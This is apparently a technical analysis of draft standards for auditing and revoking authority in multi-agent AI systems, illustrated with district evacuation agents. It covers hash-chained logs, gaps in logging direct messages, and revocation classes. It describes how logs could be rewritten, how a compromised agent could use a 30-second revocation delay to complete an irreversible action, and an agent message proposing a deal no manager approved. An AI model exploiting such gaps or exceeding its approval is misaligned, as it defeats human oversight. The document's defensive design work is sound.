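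When a session closes, the enforcer also calculates one hash that covers every entry in full. It first hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the Merkle root, remains:

- *leaf* = SHA-256(0 ‖ *entry*)
- *parent* = SHA-256(1 ‖ *left* ‖ *right*)

Here ‖ means joining the data end to end. For four entries with leaves *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the enforcer combines *a* with *b*, combines *c* with *d*, and then combines the two results to get the root. Changing one letter in any entry changes the root. The 0 and 1 prevent an attacker from passing off a pair of hashes as a log entry. The enforcer signs the root, so an auditor can recalculate it from the log and compare the result with the signed one.

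The chain is weaker than the signed root. It leaves out the identity of the policy behind a decision, so someone could change that identity without breaking the chain. Sato acknowledges this and tells anyone who relies on such details to wait for the signed root, which is available only after the session ends.

Sato also argues that an attacker who could forge the signature still couldn't repair the chain, because the two use different keys. But the formula for the chain contains no key, so anyone able to rewrite all the stored entries could recalculate every later hash. An auditor would notice only by comparing the entries with an older copy.

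None of these checks can detect an entry that was false when the enforcer signed it. Sato warns that an attacker who runs code inside a less protected enforcer could sign false records that pass every test. The strictest of three security levels addresses this with hardware that attests to the enforcer's software. At that level, the enforcer must also send a summary of each session to an external transparency log before closing the session. For a channel opened during an evacuation, the agency could also send each `DIRECT_COMM_PERMITTED` event to a log run by another team as soon as the channel opens.

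### The missing messages

The override rules require the enforcer to log one event before the first direct message. They don't require it to log any later message, or the text of any message. The required log entries are the same whether District 2's agent sends one road closure message or five hundred.

Sato's audit-record draft comes close to filling this gap. It requires every record of a policy decision to include a hash of the action the enforcer evaluated. If the enforcer evaluated each direct message separately and logged every result, the log would contain an entry for each message.

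However, the drafts don't clearly require this. In the delegation draft, Sato wants to enforce the hub-only rule without a policy evaluation "for every communication attempt". That passage is about refusing hub-only agents quickly, but an implementer might apply the same shortcut to permitted channels and evaluate only the first message.

The hash may not cover the message itself. If the enforcer hashes only the session numbers and content type in the request, every road closure message from District 2 to District 3 produces the same hash.

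Even a hash of the full text only lets an auditor confirm a copy that someone else kept, unless the message is very short. Suppose a closure message contains one of 200 roads, one of two statuses and a time of day to the minute. That gives 200 × 2 × 1,440 = 576,000 possible messages, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within seconds to find the match. The auditor could recover the message this way, but so could anyone else who can read the log.

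The decision records must also cite the law behind the policy, and a permit for road closures might have no such law to cite. Another automatic check in the audit-record draft compares what an agent did with what it declared it would do, but only for changes to governed objects. The summary that the enforcer writes when a session closes has no field for direct channels. The delegation draft already cites version -07 of the audit record, so an implementer should check whether that version adds a rule for messages.

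An operator can close the gap by having the enforcer log every message it delivers. This event is invented:

```json
{
  "event_type": "DIRECT_MESSAGE_DELIVERED",
  "channel_event_ref": "permitted-d2-d3",
  "message_number": 14,
  "initiating_session_id": "session-d2",
  "receiving_session_id": "session-d3",
  "comm_content_type": "road-closure",
  "content": {
    "road": "North Bridge",
    "status": "closed",
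    "time": "07:52"
  },
  "delivered_at": "2026-08-17T07:52:40Z",
  "gec_signature": "..."
}
```

The message number lets an auditor notice if number 13 is missing. If messages might contain personal data, the agency could keep the text in a separate store and put only a hash in the log, adding a random value before hashing to prevent anyone from guessing the text. It could later delete the text without changing the log. Sato's companion draft on data artifacts would be a natural place to define such a store.

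### Auditing the road-closure channel

An auditor could check the channel between Districts 2 and 3 in seven steps. The last column shows whether the records that Sato's drafts require are enough.

| Step | What the auditor does | Do the required records support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the agents created with `hub_only` set to `false` | Yes |
| 2 | Match each of those agents to a session | Yes, once the session has closed |
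| 3 | Match each channel event to a permit and an approval | Partly, because the event contains only a reference to the permit |
| 4 | Check that the event came before the first message | No, because the message may have no record |
| 5 | Look for direct messages on channels that have no event | No |
| 6 | Compare the messages with the allowed types | No |
| 7 | Check that the channel closed on time | Only if one of the sessions ended |

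In the first three steps, the auditor should find two exempt agents, one permit, and, if the agency logged each direction separately, two channel events. If District 4's agent is also on the exempt list, there is a serious problem, even if that agent never sent a message.

For step 3, the agency has to keep dated copies of its policies, because the log doesn't contain the permit's text. The auditor can hash a saved copy and compare it with the hash in the session summary. This works well if the policies don't change during the session, but an operator might add an emergency permit while the agents are running. Sato allows only one policy hash per summary and requires it to match the one published when the session opened. An enforcer that recorded the original hash would hide the change, and one that recorded the new hash would trigger a critical alert. The chained entries also contain the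 policy hash, so the auditor can use them to tell roughly when the policies changed, but not how.

Steps 4 and 5 need records from outside the enforcer, such as the messaging software's own log or the agents' transcripts. If District 3's transcript shows a message from District 2 at 7:35 and the channel event is timestamped 7:40, the enforcer failed to apply the rule. This comparison won't detect information the agents exchanged through a shared file.

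Step 6 requires the message text. Suppose the enforcer trusted the sender's label of "road-closure" on message 14, which reads, "Bridge closed until nine. We'll take 40 of your evacuees if you wait." An auditor who saw only the label would miss a deal that the manager never approved.

The manager who approved the channel shouldn't also audit it. Sato already keeps the system's auditors off the list of people who decide on escalated requests, and the same separation makes sense here.

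### Tracing a failure through the network

The same message records can help explain why a plan failed. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing who talks to whom helps a language model diagnose failures in a team of agents.

The MAScope system first uses the log of a run to classify the team's communication pattern as layered, centralised, decentralised or a shared pool of messages. A second model then identifies which of 14 kinds of failure happened in the run, using the log, the pattern, a description of the failures typical of that pattern and a table of how often each one occurs.

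Liu and colleagues assembled 2,220 logs: 851 from an existing collection of runs, 961 from runs with planted faults, and 408 from a single program whose communication pattern they varied. They scored the diagnoses with macro-F1, which balances missed failures against false alarms and averages the result over the 14 kinds of failure. A perfect score is 1.

| Logs | Model | Log only | Log plus information about the pattern |
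|---|---|---|---|
| Existing collection | gpt-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| Existing collection | GPT-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| Planted faults | gpt-mini | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| Planted faults | GPT-5.4 | 0.320 | 0.356 |

For the table's results on the existing collection, the researchers gave the model the correct pattern. When MAScope had to work out the pattern itself, gpt-mini scored almost as well, at 0.346. MAScope identified the pattern in 93.8% of the existing logs and 76.5% of the logs from the single program, compared with 25% for guessing.

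The doubling for gpt-mini probably overstates the value of knowing the pattern. In the existing collection, all the layered teams used ChatDev, all the centralised ones used Magentic and all the shared pools used MetaGPT. Other differences between the frameworks could therefore explain the very strong association the researchers report between pattern and type of failure (χ² = 409.9, *p* = 1.2 × 10<sup>−70</sup>). The frequency table came from 400 logs in an earlier release of the same collection, so gpt-mini may have gained mainly from learning which failures were common there. In the planted-fault runs, which used other team designs, the gains were only 0.017 and 0.036.

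An investigator may still need to know about an override. In centralised teams, failures clustered around checking the work, so an investigator who assumed that every message in the evacuation went through the orchestrator would first ask why the orchestrator missed a false road closure. If District 2's agent sent the false report directly to another agent, the orchestrator may never have seen it. The `DIRECT_COMM_PERMITTED` event would show the investigator the extra link.

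MAScope isn't designed for links that open and close during a run, and none of its four patterns is a star with one temporary sibling link. Over 1,000 runs, it costs about 6% as much as using GPT-5.4 on every log, but that saving depends on working out the pattern once and reusing it. It also takes the sender, recipient, time and content of each message as input, which is more than Sato requires an enforcer to keep for a direct channel.

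### Two other audit designs

Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* (version 1.0-DRAFT), part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, uses Merkle hashing to make changes to the log detectable, as Sato's design does. It also covers how to correlate records from five components of the toolkit, which could help with step 5 of the audit, where the auditor needs something to compare with the enforcer's own account. Before relying on it for a direct channel, an operator should confirm that it logs each delivered message and its content.

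The AUDIT proposal at the IETF addresses the wider problem of connecting audit records from different systems. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing logs often capture isolated events without showing how they relate. In their architecture, each system produces audit records and passes along enough context to connect them. An auditor could then link what a user wanted, who delegated the work, what the agents were allowed to do and what they did. This would be useful if the agents for Districts 2 and 3 belonged to different agencies, each with its own enforcer.

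AUDIT appears to be less established than Sato's delegation draft suggests. The draft calls it a working group but cites it as a "BOF", a meeting where IETF participants discuss whether to form one. The mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* also describes the charter as a proposal. The architecture draft dates from May 2026 and would have expired in November unless a newer version replaced it. An operator shouldn't build against AUDIT as if it were a settled format.

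AUDIT also might not solve the problem of direct channels. Sato lists six events that its formats should be able to hold, but they are all about creating objects or managing clusters, and `DIRECT_COMM_PERMITTED` is not among them.

### Closing a channel by stopping an agent

Sato's rules for withdrawing authority apply to an agent's whole session. If an operator simply decides to stop an agent, the revocation class is R-6, confusingly named "Operator Override". R-6 can't open a direct channel, and it can close one only by ending the session of an agent that uses the channel.

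If the agency uses R-6 on District 2's agent, the enforcer lets any single operation already in progress finish, then halts the agent. The enforcer logs who ordered the revocation, when, and whether the revocation covers only this agent or also its descendants (the agents it created and any below them).

If the operator includes descendants, the enforcer cancels all their mandates at once and records the cancellations as a single event. Revoking the orchestrator this way would stop the entire evacuation system. Revoking District 2's agent would stop its simulation agents, but not District 3's agent, which is a sibling.

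District 3's agent might not learn that District 2's agent has stopped, and could keep holding its buses for a convoy that is no longer coming. Sato requires the enforcer to notify agents that share a governed object with the revoked agent, but the two districts have separate route plans. The enforcer does notify the orchestrator, which would then have to tell District 3's agent.

Stopping an agent can also lock its work. If District 2's agent has taken an irreversible step since its last natural stopping point, such as sending buses onto the bridge, Sato classes its work as partly complete. A person must then review the affected objects before anyone can use them again. Closing even a small channel might therefore leave the agency unable to edit District 2's route plan until that review is done.

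If the operator later lets the work continue, it resumes in a new session. A permit that names the old session number would no longer match, so the channel would stay closed. The operator could also leave direct messages out of the new mandate.

### The 30 seconds after a revocation

When the operator revokes District 2's agent, its authority ends immediately in the enforcer's registry, but the agent may not have received the signal to stop. Sato sets a limit of 30 seconds for the signal to reach every affected session in a single network region, and allows systems spread over several regions to take longer if they declare it. One passage of the draft recommends the 30-second limit, another requires it, and a list of open issues leaves undecided how binding it is.

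An agent that doesn't confirm in time counts as unresponsive. The enforcer then revokes it under class R-3, marks the state of its work as unknown and alerts a person. Auditors could misread R-3, because Sato uses it in version -06 of the audit-record draft for a failed check on the enforcer's own identity.

The agent can keep working during those 30 seconds. Sato describes an attacker who controls an agent deep in the tree and uses the delay to complete an irreversible action. To prevent this, the enforcer must check the registry in the same uninterruptible operation that commits such an action. If the agent has lost its authority, the action fails.

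This protection doesn't clearly extend to direct messages, which change no governed object. In the earlier example, Districts 2 and 3 exchanged 250 updates an hour, so about two more could pass between them in 30 seconds, and one false closure would be enough to reroute a convoy. The enforcer should also check the registry before delivering each direct message. It already handles every message, so it could block the next one without waiting for the agent to confirm anything.

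### When a refusal should lead to revocation

Neither draft requires revocation after a `HUB_ONLY_VIOLATION`. The closest rule is R-2, which halts an agent for attempting something outside its mandate.

R-2 fits even less well if an exempt agent misuses its channel, for example by trying to send shelter numbers. Sending direct messages is within the agent's mandate, so it isn't clear that the enforcer should do anything beyond refusing the message.

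Sato lists the events that must alert an auditor immediately, but the list includes neither hub-only violations nor the opening of a direct channel, so the operator might not hear about either. An operator could add a rule that alerts a person the first time the enforcer refuses a message on an approved channel and closes the channel after the third refusal. One refusal may come from a harmless formatting error, but repeated attempts to send the wrong content suggest that the agent is confused or compromised.

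### Closing the channel while both agents keep working

The agency will usually want to close the channel and let both agents carry on, but Sato doesn't explain how. The draft has no event for closing a channel, and both agents' spawn records will still exempt them from the hub-only rule.

Deleting the permit withdraws the override if the enforcer evaluates every message. If the enforcer evaluated only the first message and reused the result, deleting the permit would not stop later messages. Deleting it also changes the policy hash mid-session, which creates the same auditing problem as adding it.

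A switch outside the policies would avoid this. The operator could add one condition to the permit when writing it:

```
context.direct_channel_open == true
```

The enforcer would supply this value with every request, and only the operator could change it. If the enforcer failed to supply it, Cedar would ignore the permit and deny the message by default. An operator who uses a forbid to guard against broad permits should add the same condition to its "unless" clause. Like the other forbids, this forbid works only if the enforcer always supplies the value.

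The agency could then close the channel in five steps:

1. The operator sets the value to `false`, or the enforcer does so automatically at the declared closing time. The enforcer refuses the next direct message.
2. The enforcer logs who closed the channel, when, and the number of the last message it delivered.
3. The orchestrator tells both agents to send road closures through it again. Without this step, District 3's agent might take silence to mean that the bridge is still open.
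4. If the agency closed the channel because of a false message, the orchestrator checks what District 3's agent did after receiving it. Closing the channel doesn't remove the message from that agent's context.
5. At the next convenient point, the orchestrator replaces both agents with hub-only ones.

Stopping an agent is still the better choice in some situations:

| Situation | Suitable action | Who can let the agent's work resume? |
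|---|---|---|
| The other crossing reopens, so the districts no longer need the channel | Close the channel only | Nobody needs to, because both agents keep working |
| The agency planned in advance to replace the agents after three hours | R-5, a scheduled rotation, which waits for a natural stopping point where possible | The operator |
| District 2's agent keeps sending unreliable reports | R-6 | The operator, who must notify the human principal |
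| An attacker may have stolen the agent's credentials | R-8, for a compromised agent, which immediately stops it and all its descendants | Only the human principal |

Sato added R-8, the most urgent reason to stop an agent, to the delegation draft in version -04. The revocation record in version -06 of the audit-record draft accepts only R-1 to R-6, so an enforcer that follows both drafts would have no valid code for recording an R-8 revocation.
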